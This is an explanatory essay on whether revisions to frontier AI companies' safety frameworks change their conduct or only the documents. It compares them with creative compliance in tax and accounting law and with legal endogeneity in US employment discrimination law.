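# Do revisions to frontier AI safety frameworks change practice or only the documents?

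## What frontier safety frameworks are and who reviews them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable, or "frontier", models for severe risks, and what it must have in place before it uses or releases a model that proves dangerous. These risks could cause mass death or enormous economic damage. They include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape their operators' control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by the end of 2025, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have built frameworks into their rules.

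Companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Critics argue that many such revisions make a document easier to defend without changing what the company does. Others see the revisions as corrections to early guesses in a new field.

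### The basic clause

Most frameworks rest on one kind of promise. A simplified version might read:

> If tests show that a model can substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, we will not release it until we have filters that block such requests, monitoring that catches attempts to get around the filters, and security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights.

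The weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without any filters. The level of ability in the first half of the clause is called a capability threshold, and the filters, monitoring and security are called safeguards. Deployment means releasing the model, but also its use by the company's own staff and systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of promise an "if-then commitment" and gives almost the same example.

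Applying the clause requires judgment. Company employees decide what "substantially" means, whether the testers drew out everything the model can do, and whether the filters are good enough.

The first framework, version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), set a capability threshold. A model crossed it if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks testing for an early ability to replicate without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic promised security that would make theft of the weights unlikely for anyone other than a state. Before deployment, world-class experts had to try to extract catastrophic help from the model and fail. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts both better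 methods and more computation. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin, so that training would not pass the threshold between tests. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a scale from low to critical for each of four kinds of risk, and OpenAI committed to scoring every model before and after applying safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, which concerned what a model could do underneath its safety training, OpenAI's release rule depended on the score after safeguards, so a generous view of the safeguards would lower the score.

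### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which advised Anthropic on the text of its policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, defines an RSP as a developer's statement of what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR thought wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

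OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the commitments in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The law firm Freshfields writes in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each signatory agreed to publish a framework, name the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

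Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Among the signatories, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared.

The twelve frameworks differ in what they include. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. All twelve have a provision for updating the policy, including the three that have no capability threshold to revise.

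### Who reviews a framework, and what they can see

Outside graders read what companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria for SaferAI, a research nonprofit. They considered only the frameworks and excluded even system cards, the reports that companies publish with a model on its tests and safeguards. They acknowledge that a careful company with a thin framework can therefore score below one that has a detailed framework but follows it poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, uses more sources. Its researchers gather system cards, news reports and benchmark results, and they also survey the companies, five of nine of which responded for the 2026 edition. Even so, the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim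 and must assume that their official reports are truthful.

Auditors see more, because a company gives them access to some of its records, staff or systems. How much they see depends on the terms of the audit. Stelling and colleagues separate audits that check whether a company followed its own procedure from audits that check whether the safeguards work or whether the company judged the risk correctly. An auditor who checks only procedure can confirm that the right executive signed the right report on time without checking whether the report was true. Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that provided for an outside review about once a year, limited to procedural compliance. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits across the industry.

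Regulators and courts can demand internal records and impose penalties, which graders and invited auditors cannot do. But where the law uses a company's own framework as the standard, as California's now does, officials start from text that the company wrote.

Some reviewers therefore judge the document separately from the conduct it describes. Paper defensibility here means how well a framework stands up to a reviewer who sees little besides the document. It matters most with graders and least with an auditor who has full access to the company.

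### Four combinations of text and practice

A revision can change a framework's text, the company's practice, both or neither. Suppose a company has promised that outside experts will spend four weeks trying to break a model's misuse filters before each release.

| Text | Practice | What happens at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The company replaces "four weeks" with "an appropriate period". The experts still take four weeks, and each model comes out on the day it would have come out anyway. |
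| Changed | Changed | The company writes "six weeks" and keeps to it. The next release slips by a fortnight. |
| Unchanged | Changed | The policy still reads "four weeks", but managers now give the experts an early build, so nobody outside tests the version that customers get. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The company leaves the policy alone, and the experts test as before. |

The first row is a drafting change, in which the text changes but no decision, safeguard or release changes with it. The second and third rows are substantive changes, because the company does something different. A substantive change can make a model safer or less safe, and it can happen with no revision for anyone to notice, as in the third row.

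The classification in the first row can change over time. The wording "an appropriate period" makes no practical difference while the experts still get their four weeks. But if the company is running late against a competitor a year later, it could allow them five days without breaking its commitment. The revision is a drafting change when it is published, but it makes a substantive change possible later, so an outsider who labels it on publication day has to guess whether that change will follow.

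### The critical claim

A company that publishes a framework chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results, decides whether the safeguards suffice, and can amend the document if the conclusion is inconvenient. Most people who review the company see mainly the document. Critics can therefore predict that revisions will expand passages that reviewers reward and that require little of the company, such as those on committees, reporting lines and catalogues of risks. They can also predict that companies will soften passages that could one day stop a release, since a company can only be caught breaking a promise if the promise was firm. This can happen without bad faith. Lawyers remove liabilities, policy staff answer last year's criticisms, and product teams ship on schedule. After enough revisions, the company has a document that is very hard to fault but releases its models much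 as it would have without one.

Scholars of tax and accounting use the term "creative compliance" for satisfying the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, which would explain how a company can keep to its framework and still do as it likes. Research on US employment law has also found that organisations' own policies come to define what counts as complying with the law. This process, called legal endogeneity, would explain why a regulator might accept the company's behaviour.

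Some of what graders report fits the prediction that critics would make, of more text and softer promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause. These findings are about text, from reviewers who had little else to go on, and they don't show whether any model came out sooner or with weaker safeguards as a result. The worry is about as old as the frameworks. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, broadly welcomed OpenAI's first version but observed that it depended on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

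The claim is about many revisions, not all of them. One case of a framework delaying a release would not refute it, but a series of such cases would.

### Two rival accounts

The companies say they revise their frameworks because they are learning, and they said so in advance, which makes the explanation somewhat more credible. Anthropic described writing its first policy as "building the airplane while flying it", because the rules had to cover systems that nobody had yet built. Announcing that policy, Anthropic (2023) predicted that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". OpenAI called its framework a "living document" and its risk levels speculative. When Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the first version, the company said it was accounting for "the lessons we've learned over the last year". This is plausible given the numbers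 in the 2023 text, since nobody had evidence that fourfold was the right interval between tests or sixfold the right margin. It would be odd for a company never to revise such figures.

If companies revise their frameworks because they are learning, however, they should sometimes find that a threshold was too lax or a safeguard too weak, and tighten it even when that is inconvenient. If the lessons always make it easier to release models on schedule, learning becomes a less convincing explanation. Revisions can also be compared with what Anthropic said in its original framework. It expected most updates to be incremental, and foresaw a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

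According to the other rival account, some promises have become weaker, but weakening them was justified. A promise that a company will not keep does harm because employees stay, legislators hold off on regulating, and competitors make plans, all expecting a pause that will never come. If the company now knows that it would not stop alone while others carried on, it should say so. Stelling and colleagues object to unexplained revisions, but they treat Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitment in early 2026 differently because the company published its reasoning at length.

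This defence and the critical claim predict roughly the same record, in which the text softens and conduct doesn't change. They disagree about whether the old promise constrained the company. If the company was never going to keep the promise, the revision removed a falsehood and left the public better informed. If the promise had some influence, because staff could cite it in meetings or executives feared bad press, the revision removed a real constraint, and being open about the change doesn't restore it. Without some limit, the defence would also excuse dropping any promise, since a company can always say it was never going to keep it.

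### Why comparing two versions cannot settle it

Graders compare a framework's old and new text to see what was removed, but this doesn't show whether the company's practice changed. For instance, Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in its governance, and that version 3.0 replaced them with "appropriate governance function". The three councils may still meet, Google may have merged them into a stronger body, or it may have stopped convening them, and the new wording would fit any of these. Stelling and colleagues likewise conclude that a company can tighten its internal process while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse, and that an outsider cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

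Better records would help in part, because dated evidence of when a safeguard went live, which release slipped and who delayed it would show whether practice changed around the time the text did. That evidence would not show that the text caused the change, since a company may also strengthen its filters after an attack or hold back a model that is not good enough to sell. The most important clauses are the hardest to test this way. If a company deletes a promise to pause that no model has yet triggered, its conduct can be identical before and after the deletion. The difference appears only when a model arrives that would have triggered the old clause, and by then that clause no longer applies.

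## Creative compliance in tax and accounting

Tax and accounting law has a much longer record than AI of how firms respond to tighter rules. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, spent about 25 years interviewing lawyers, accountants, bankers and regulators about these responses, partly with Christopher Whelan. Their article "The Elusive Spirit of the Law" (1991) analysed how firms and their advisers argued against changes to tax and accounting regulation. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001) gave a general account of the practice she calls creative compliance.

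A person who receives a tax bill can pay it willingly, pay it and complain, or hide the money. Someone with good lawyers can also rearrange their affairs so that, on a literal reading, the tax no longer applies. This is creative compliance, which follows the letter of the law but not its purpose. Taxpayers who lose in court must pay the tax, but they usually avoid the stigma of fraud because they had a legal argument.

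McBarnet traces the practice to the gaps and exceptions that the wording of any law leaves, and to some people's habit of treating that wording as material to work on instead of as a policy to carry out. Precise definitions suit these people best, because an adviser can see exactly what falls outside them.

### Getting round a definition

Suppose a firm has debt of 100 and shareholders' equity of 100, which gives it a debt ratio of 1.0. Its bank can demand early repayment if the ratio goes any higher, so the firm cannot borrow more. The law requires the firm's accounts to include the debts of its subsidiaries, and defines a subsidiary as a company in which the firm owns more than half the shares.

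The firm's advisers set up a company in which the firm owns exactly half of the shares and a friendly investor owns the rest. The firm moves 60 of its debt into this company, together with assets worth 60, and guarantees the debt. It leaves this debt out of its own accounts on the grounds that it doesn't own more than half of the company. Those accounts now show debt of 40 against equity of 100, a ratio of 0.4. But the firm must still pay if the new company can't, so its real exposure hasn't changed.

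Legislators then widen the definition to cover any company that the firm controls, and the 60 of debt returns to the firm's accounts. The advisers find a second firm with the same problem, and the two firms set up a joint venture that they own equally and neither controls. Each firm moves 60 of debt into the venture and guarantees that debt.

| Stage | Debt in the accounts | Reported ratio | Debt the firm may have to pay |
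|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Half-owned company | 40 | 0.4 | 100 |
| New definition | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Joint venture | 40 | 0.4 | 100 |

With a reported debt-to-equity ratio of 0.4, the firm can borrow another 50 without the bank objecting. Its reported ratio would then be 0.9, but the debt it might have to pay would be 1.5 times its equity.

British companies did much the same in the 1980s with orphan subsidiaries. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. In one simple design McBarnet describes, A held half of B's shares and A's bank held the other half, in a different class. Each appointed half of the directors, but A's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's. A therefore controlled the board's decisions without meeting either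 test, so it could leave B's losses and borrowings out of its accounts.

Strict enforcement of the letter of the law had made this easier to defend. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors at Argyll, who had included in their group accounts a company that they did not yet fully own but, they argued, effectively controlled. The Department of Trade then stated that firms must keep to the specific definitions, so companies with orphan subsidiaries could argue that the law required them to keep these out of the accounts.

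In 1989 Parliament replaced the old tests with a broad test of whether one company had a "participating interest" in another and actually exercised control over it. Legislators refused to define these terms further so that advisers would have no detailed wording to exploit. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures owned 50/50 and claiming that neither partner exercised control.

The search for a new design can begin quickly, as a later American case shows. The energy company Enron collapsed after hiding liabilities in special-purpose entities, and in January 2003 the US accounting standard-setter issued a rule that brought more such entities onto balance sheets. McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, quotes a research report on "practical solutions to avoid consolidation" that the bank Nomura published less than two months after the rule. One option was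 to restructure deals to fit an exclusion in the rule, and another was to spread an entity's risks and benefits among so many parties that nobody held a majority. The report's "holy grail" was a defensible way of measuring those interests that did not track the real risks closely, so that a bank could disperse the interests on paper while keeping the real risks and benefits.

This research is good evidence that the mechanism exists and that respectable firms used it, but weaker evidence of how common the practice was. McBarnet calls it pervasive, and her interviewees at banks and law firms described it as routine, but she doesn't count the firms that responded to the new definition by putting the debt back on their books. *Regulatory arbitrage through financial innovation*, a case study of companies that used convertible securities to improve their accounting ratios, found that auditors,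 analysts and the media had all failed to restrain them.

### What regulators tried

When companies design new schemes around each new definition, regulators can try writing rules that depend less on definitions. Britain's Accounting Standards Board did this with FRS5, a purpose-based standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. The standard took nine years and four drafts, because critics called it vague and impractical. They also demanded guidance, and some firms then treated its worked examples as new rules. McBarnet reports that by 2001 the panel that enforced accounting standards had used FRS5 once, against a small company.

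The panel also had an overriding principle, the requirement in company law that accounts give "a true and fair view". Soon after its creation in 1991, it announced that it would use the principle against accounts that were technically correct but misleading, but ten years later it had never done so. Most of the companies it pursued had broken a specific rule and cited the principle as their reason. Some companies argued that they could satisfy the principle by giving the fair picture in the notes while the figures, which banks and analysts use to calculate their ratios, followed the rules literally.

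General anti-avoidance rules let the authorities disregard a scheme designed mainly to avoid tax. British judges developed a doctrine of this kind in the 1980s, beginning with the *Ramsay* case, which concerned a circle of loans and share sales that created an artificial loss. The judges remarked that the transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Advisers responded with schemes that ran for longer, contained some real uncertainty, and came with careful minutes recording a business purpose. Australia put a general rule into statute, and by 1999 an official review had called for a clear statement of where it would not apply.

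Regulators had reason to be cautious, because a court defeat could destroy a new power. The UK tax authority therefore made its inspectors get central clearance before they invoked *Ramsay*. An unused power may also deter people, as long as they are unsure of its reach, so a low count of enforcement actions doesn't prove that the broad standards failed. McBarnet answers that practitioners kept using schemes they called "bullish". But her evidence mostly covers broad standards with little enforcement, and it doesn't show how firms would have responded to more enforcement.

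In a few cases, regulators and prosecutors have held firms to more than the letter of the rules. In 2006 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, enforced its general principles against Citigroup and Deutsche Bank over conduct that its specific rules did not cover. This filled gaps in the rules, which is easier than acting against a firm that has complied with them. After Enron, US prosecutors agreed to hold off charging several banks if they met certain conditions. Merrill Lynch, for example, had to set up a committee of senior executives to review complex deals and reject any intended to produce misleading accounts, even if the deals were lawful. McBarnet suggests using such committees more widely, but as a promising idea rather than a proven remedy.

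### The case for planning within the rules

Firms and their advisers have a serious reply. A business needs to know what a transaction will cost before entering into it, and it can know that only if the words of the law settle the question. Cornut St-Pierre (2019), in *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers*, quotes a definition of tax planning as "the ordering of one's affairs" to reduce the tax otherwise payable. Anyone who puts savings in a tax-free account does that. If an official can later look past the words and appeal to their purpose, the law becomes retrospective and varies with the official. British solicitors' and accountants' bodies jointly made this case after *Ramsay*. In *Formalism*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1988) gives a more general defence of what lawyers disparage as "formalistic". He argues that the language of a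 rule can restrict the people who apply it, and that sometimes it should.

People can also loosen a rule by appealing to its purpose. In *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021) studied people in Britain who broke the 2020 Covid-19 lockdown restrictions and justified it by saying they had kept to the spirit of the law. An AI company could similarly skip a test that its framework requires because it judged that an earlier test had already served the purpose.

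McBarnet accepts that the uncertainty created by broad principles is a drawback, but she responds that regulators turned to them because firms had abused the specific rules. The saver and the orphan subsidiary are easy enough to tell apart, because Parliament wanted people to use the savings account. A rule's purpose gives less guidance in cases between these two. For example, banks designed securities to count as debt for tax and as equity for safety rules, and one British regulator wondered whether they were "admirable alchemy or invidious innovation".

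A firm has a much weaker claim to certainty about what a rule requires when it wrote the rule itself. An AI company that finds its own framework unclear can clarify it, and it can hardly complain of being surprised by a purpose it announced. The employees, customers and officials who rely on the text are the ones who need certainty.

### When the company can amend the rule

Because AI companies write their own safety frameworks, they can also avoid a rule more directly than taxpayers can. Some British universities avoided value added tax on heating fuel by selling their boilers, which stayed in the basement, to separate companies and buying back the hot water. They needed contracts, a second company and a lawyer's opinion because they could not change the tax code. An AI company can edit an inconvenient clause and then comply with the letter of its framework without restructuring anything.

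An amendment of this kind resembles the creative compliance of McBarnet's firms when a company removes a constraint but still claims the protection that the constraint was supposed to provide. A company that openly drops a promise to pause has changed its policy. It may do so because it decides the purpose of its own voluntary framework, whereas Parliament decides the purpose of a tax.

The second change is that the company judges its own compliance. The firms McBarnet studied liked precise rules because someone else would apply them, and they could tell from a precise rule what that person would have to accept. A company that applies its own framework has reason to prefer vague thresholds, which leave the decision to the company. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles for frontier AI, because the risks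 are poorly understood and detailed rules would soon be out of date. But it pairs those principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties. A broadly worded framework applied only by the company that wrote it lacks that oversight.

If companies revise their frameworks to escape constraint, three things should be visible from outside.

**If companies practise creative compliance, they should soften clauses shortly before those clauses would bind.** Checking this requires the dates of the revision, the test results and the release. Timing alone won't establish the motive, because a company also learns most about a threshold as its models approach it. If a company tightened a clause just before a planned release and then delayed the release, that would count against the prediction.

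**Revisions can be expected to remove numbers from thresholds and replace firm commitments with discretionary language, and there is already some evidence of both.** *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found a similar shift at xAI, whose August 2025 framework used discretionary language where the February version had used "would".

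These figures need some care. The same revisions added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share of changes that weakened a commitment to just under half. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputes. A company may also have dropped a number because it was a guess, but a company that had learned something about the right figure would be expected to publish it.

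**Companies will probably look for workarounds when their frameworks become hard to amend.** A company may find it awkward to weaken a clause again so soon after bad press, or a law may hold it to the published text. Like McBarnet's firms, it would then probably keep its conduct just outside the framework's definitions. It might describe a new model as an update to an old one, or release it to too few users to count as a deployment. The disputed readings of frameworks at OpenAI and Google in February 2026 are possible examples. If a company applied its full safeguards to a borderline model when the wording didn't require them, that would be evidence against this prediction.

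## Legal endogeneity in US employment discrimination law

The firms McBarnet studied knew they were working around a rule. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how a law can end up just as weak while most of the people involved believe they are obeying it. She focused on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and related statutes that forbid employers to discriminate by race, sex or age. Virtually all American companies now have policies against discrimination. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) argues that many of these policies do little to change who gets promoted or paid well, but that courts have come to accept them as evidence of fair treatment.

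She called the process legal endogeneity. "Endogenous" means coming from inside the system under study, and here the standard that courts apply to employers comes from the employers themselves.

### From a vague statute to a company policy

The statutes forbid discrimination, but none explicitly requires a particular office or procedure to prevent it, as Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) note in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. Large employers in the late 1960s therefore faced a new legal risk without instructions for avoiding it.

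Personnel managers, consultants and lawyers told employers how serious the legal risk was and which measures would reduce it. Lawyers assured their clients that the right internal procedures could protect them from liability. Over the next few decades, the same measures spread from firm to firm: equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures, panels for personnel decisions, and "progressive discipline", a fixed series of warnings before dismissal.

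Edelman called these measures symbolic structures. *Laurie Edelman* (Nakamura, 2023), a tribute by a former student who became a government lawyer, quotes her definition of one as "a policy or procedure that is infused with value irrespective of its effectiveness". A symbolic structure can therefore be effective. One grievance office may get abusive supervisors dismissed while another files every complaint and does nothing. Both are symbolic structures if outsiders value them without checking whether they work.

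Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice. Krieger and colleagues cite research on firms that appointed equal opportunity officers without giving them authority to change anything, and on managers who used formal performance reviews to cover up discrimination. Nakamura gives an example from the courts' own workplace, where a federal judicial council considered allegations of misconduct by a magistrate judge in New Mexico in 2022. The council found that many of the judge's employees had not reported the behaviour because they feared retaliation, and that others had not known whether it counted as abusive.

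Managers also recast legal claims as management problems. Suppose an employee complains that her supervisor never promotes Black staff. The officer who hears the complaint has a background in settling workplace disputes and sees two people who don't get on. He arranges a conversation between them and records the complaint as resolved, but the supervisor's promotion decisions don't change. Krieger and colleagues describe a similar shift in the language of personnel departments, which came to talk about racism as personality conflicts or poor communication and expanded "diversity" to include differences in how people dress.

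These ideas reach the courts through the lawyers on both sides. An employer's lawyer presents the grievance procedure as evidence of fairness. The employee's lawyer may consider her case weaker because she never used the procedure. Most federal judges have led organisations or represented large ones, so they already associate such procedures with good management. If the judge accepts the procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, other employers learn from the ruling that they should have one too.

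### Counting deference in a thousand opinions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the judicial stage of this process on 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They sampled from about 51,000 district (trial) and circuit (appeal) court opinions under the relevant statutes in the legal database Westlaw. They put each court level's opinions in date order and took every fiftieth, moving to the next case if the selected one did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. They excluded the Supreme Court because it decides few cases and its rulings affect the outcomes of later cases.

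Law students with at least 100 hours of training in the coding scheme read every opinion and looked for 45 kinds of organisational structure. They recorded three things about a structure:

| Code | What the judge did | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Mentioned the structure | "The company has a grievance procedure." |
| Relevance | Treated it as bearing on whether discrimination occurred | "We must consider whether the plaintiff used the procedure." |
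| Deference | Inferred from it that the employer did not discriminate, without properly examining whether it worked | "Given the procedure, we see no sign of discrimination." |

Courts deferred in several ways, which Krieger and colleagues illustrate with cases. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination, noting that the dismissed man had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The judges never considered whether the procedure was any good. In other opinions, the judge called a structure adequate while describing facts that showed otherwise. The court in *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988) accepted a rating system for choosing whom to lay off, and dismissed as irrelevant the evidence that the employer had later changed the system and had scored the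 plaintiff far too low on one criterion.

Some judges acknowledged that a structure was defective and relied on it anyway. The harassment policy in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) required the plaintiff to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. It also did not guarantee protection against retaliation. The court ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

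A judge who examined a structure even briefly did not count as deferring, whatever the judge concluded. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives together. The court ruled for her after finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to her until she filed her complaint, and would not have broken it by promoting her.

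Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated structures as relevant and deferred to them. Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions and published the rates as seven-year moving averages. In the district courts, deference to at least one structure appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the circuit courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

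The early rates are less certain than the later ones, because the average opinion in the sample dates from 1990 and few come from before 1980. The share of opinions with deference could also rise because more employers had policies for judges to cite, even if judges treated each policy as they always had. Edelman's theory includes both the spread of policies and a change in how judges treat them, since the spread makes the policies look normal to judges, but the percentages alone don't separate the two.

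Judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the claim required them to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. The main example is "disparate treatment", in which the employee must show that the employer meant to discriminate. Judges cannot see intent, so they rely on a tidy personnel file instead. Deference was more common in these cases than in hostile work environment cases, even though the Supreme Court had expressly made harassment policies and grievance procedures relevant to the latter in 1998. This makes it harder to explain deference as judges simply following the Court's instructions.

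### What deference cost employees

Krieger and colleagues then compared deference with case outcomes, controlling for the plaintiff's race, sex and occupation, the type of claim, the court and the year. The employee's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds for each structure to which a judge deferred. An employee with a 43 percent chance of at least a partial victory, the average in the sample, would have about a 20 percent chance if the judge deferred to a single policy without examining its adequacy. That is almost the same as the roughly 19 percent chance if the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate.

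Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures without examining them as they approved after examining them. When they did examine structures, they rejected almost as many as they approved. They probably looked hardest where something seemed wrong, so defects may have been less common among the unexamined structures, but it would be surprising if nearly all of those were sound.

The association might also arise because judges decide for the employer first and then cite the policy to justify it. Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out from written opinions, but give two reasons to doubt that it explains most of the pattern. First, deference made the largest difference in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. Second, the association was just as strong in 450 opinions on employers' requests to win disparate treatment cases without a trial.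 Judges ruling on these requests must draw every reasonable inference in the employee's favour, but deference means drawing one for the employer. A judge who did this knowingly would risk reversal on appeal.

Weak claims are a harder problem for the study, because they could explain both the deference and the employee's defeat. A judge who thinks a claim is hopeless has little reason to investigate the employer's grievance procedure. The study does not directly control for the strength of the employee's evidence, so the effect of deference may be smaller than the figures suggest. Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction of cause matters little to their theory, because employers who read the rulings learn that companies with policies win, whatever the judge's reasons.

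Most complaints also never lead to a judicial opinion. Krieger and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, because some employees drop their claims after a lawyer tells them they should have used the internal procedure. But effective grievance offices also keep cases out of court by settling them fairly. The opinions may therefore overrepresent failed procedures, which makes them better evidence about judges than about employers in general.

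### A process that does not need bad faith

Unlike creative compliance, legal endogeneity can occur without anyone designing a way around a rule. A personnel manager may believe in the grievance procedure, the company's lawyer may sincerely recommend it, and the judge may take it as an ordinary sign of a decent employer. Krieger and colleagues concluded that deference was "not primarily a matter of conscious strategy by judges". They explain it as a mental shortcut. The judge assumes that rational, well-run companies don't discriminate, sees the usual signs of a well-run company, and unknowingly infers that this one doesn't discriminate.

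However, their evidence on intent is about judges, and employers may be more calculating. Charles Epp, who has written on policing and race, praised *Working Law* for showing how managers' strategies "inoculate employment practices from challenge". That sounds closer to McBarnet's account. The two processes can also occur together, as when one company adopts a hollow policy to protect itself and many others copy it because it has become standard practice.

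The difference between creative compliance and legal endogeneity affects what would count as evidence about AI companies. An email in which an executive proposed softening a threshold before a launch would be evidence of creative compliance. Legal endogeneity wouldn't produce such an email, because a safety team can believe in its framework, and an outside reviewer can sincerely praise it, without either having checked whether it changes any release. Showing that the people involved are sincere therefore doesn't answer the critics.

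### Krawiec on cosmetic compliance

Liability rules can give companies a financial reason to adopt policies that merely look effective. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) examined the many areas of American law, such as environmental and securities law, in which a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. She found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not.

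Her argument starts with a court that has to decide, after an offence, whether the company's programme was effective. The offence is the obvious sign of failure, but the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations stated that it did not by itself prove the programme ineffective. This was reasonable, since even a well-meaning company with thousands of employees will have some who break the law. But a court that sets the offence aside has to rely on the programme's outward features, such as a code of conduct or a training course, and a company can copy those without changing how it does business.

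A company that profits from misconduct may buy a standard compliance programme because it offers cheap protection. A company that tries to prevent misconduct may buy the same programme, even if it already has honest managers and sensible incentives, because a court would treat it harshly for lacking one if an employee broke the law. The court sees identical programmes, so it underpunishes misconduct at the first company. The second has spent money on something it may not have needed. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training alone, with mixed results.

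She objected that the legal rule rewards both kinds of company equally, and that the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes help decide what the rule means, even though they have a stake in courts continuing to value those programmes. She didn't claim that most companies resemble the first kind. In her view, most managers no doubt want to prevent violations.

*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay on financial regulation in a symposium about Edelman's book, highlights three factors that she identified as contributing to symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. Together with Krawiec's point about the intermediaries' interests, these factors indicate fairly precisely when to expect symbolic compliance. Ambiguous law has to be interpreted, the intermediaries who interpret it gain from recommending a programme, and without a measure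 of results it is hard to show that the programme failed.

### Policies that changed who became a manager

Some structures do increase the number of women and minorities in management. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied which corporate diversity measures had this effect. According to Krieger and colleagues' summary, the effective structures set tangible goals that the organisation would have to answer for. Their example is an agreement between an employer and the federal office that oversees government contractors, with targets and dates for hiring or promoting women and minorities. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minority staff were among the most common measures, but they did little and may have harmed some groups.

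If a company promises to promote ten women by December, an official can check the personnel records to see whether it did, whereas a promise of diversity training is kept once everyone has attended, even if no women are promoted. This is probably part of why the first kind of promise works better, though a federal agency could also press employers to keep the agreements. The results don't show that a company would benefit as much from setting its own numerical target and checking its own progress.

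These findings limit what Edelman's theory can explain. It explains why a structure spreads and why judges trust it, but a grievance procedure with real authority might spread for the same reasons. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another essay from the symposium, therefore examines when symbolic structures might be effective. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly partly answer this for diversity programmes. A critic who has shown only that a policy is symbolic still needs evidence that it is ineffective.

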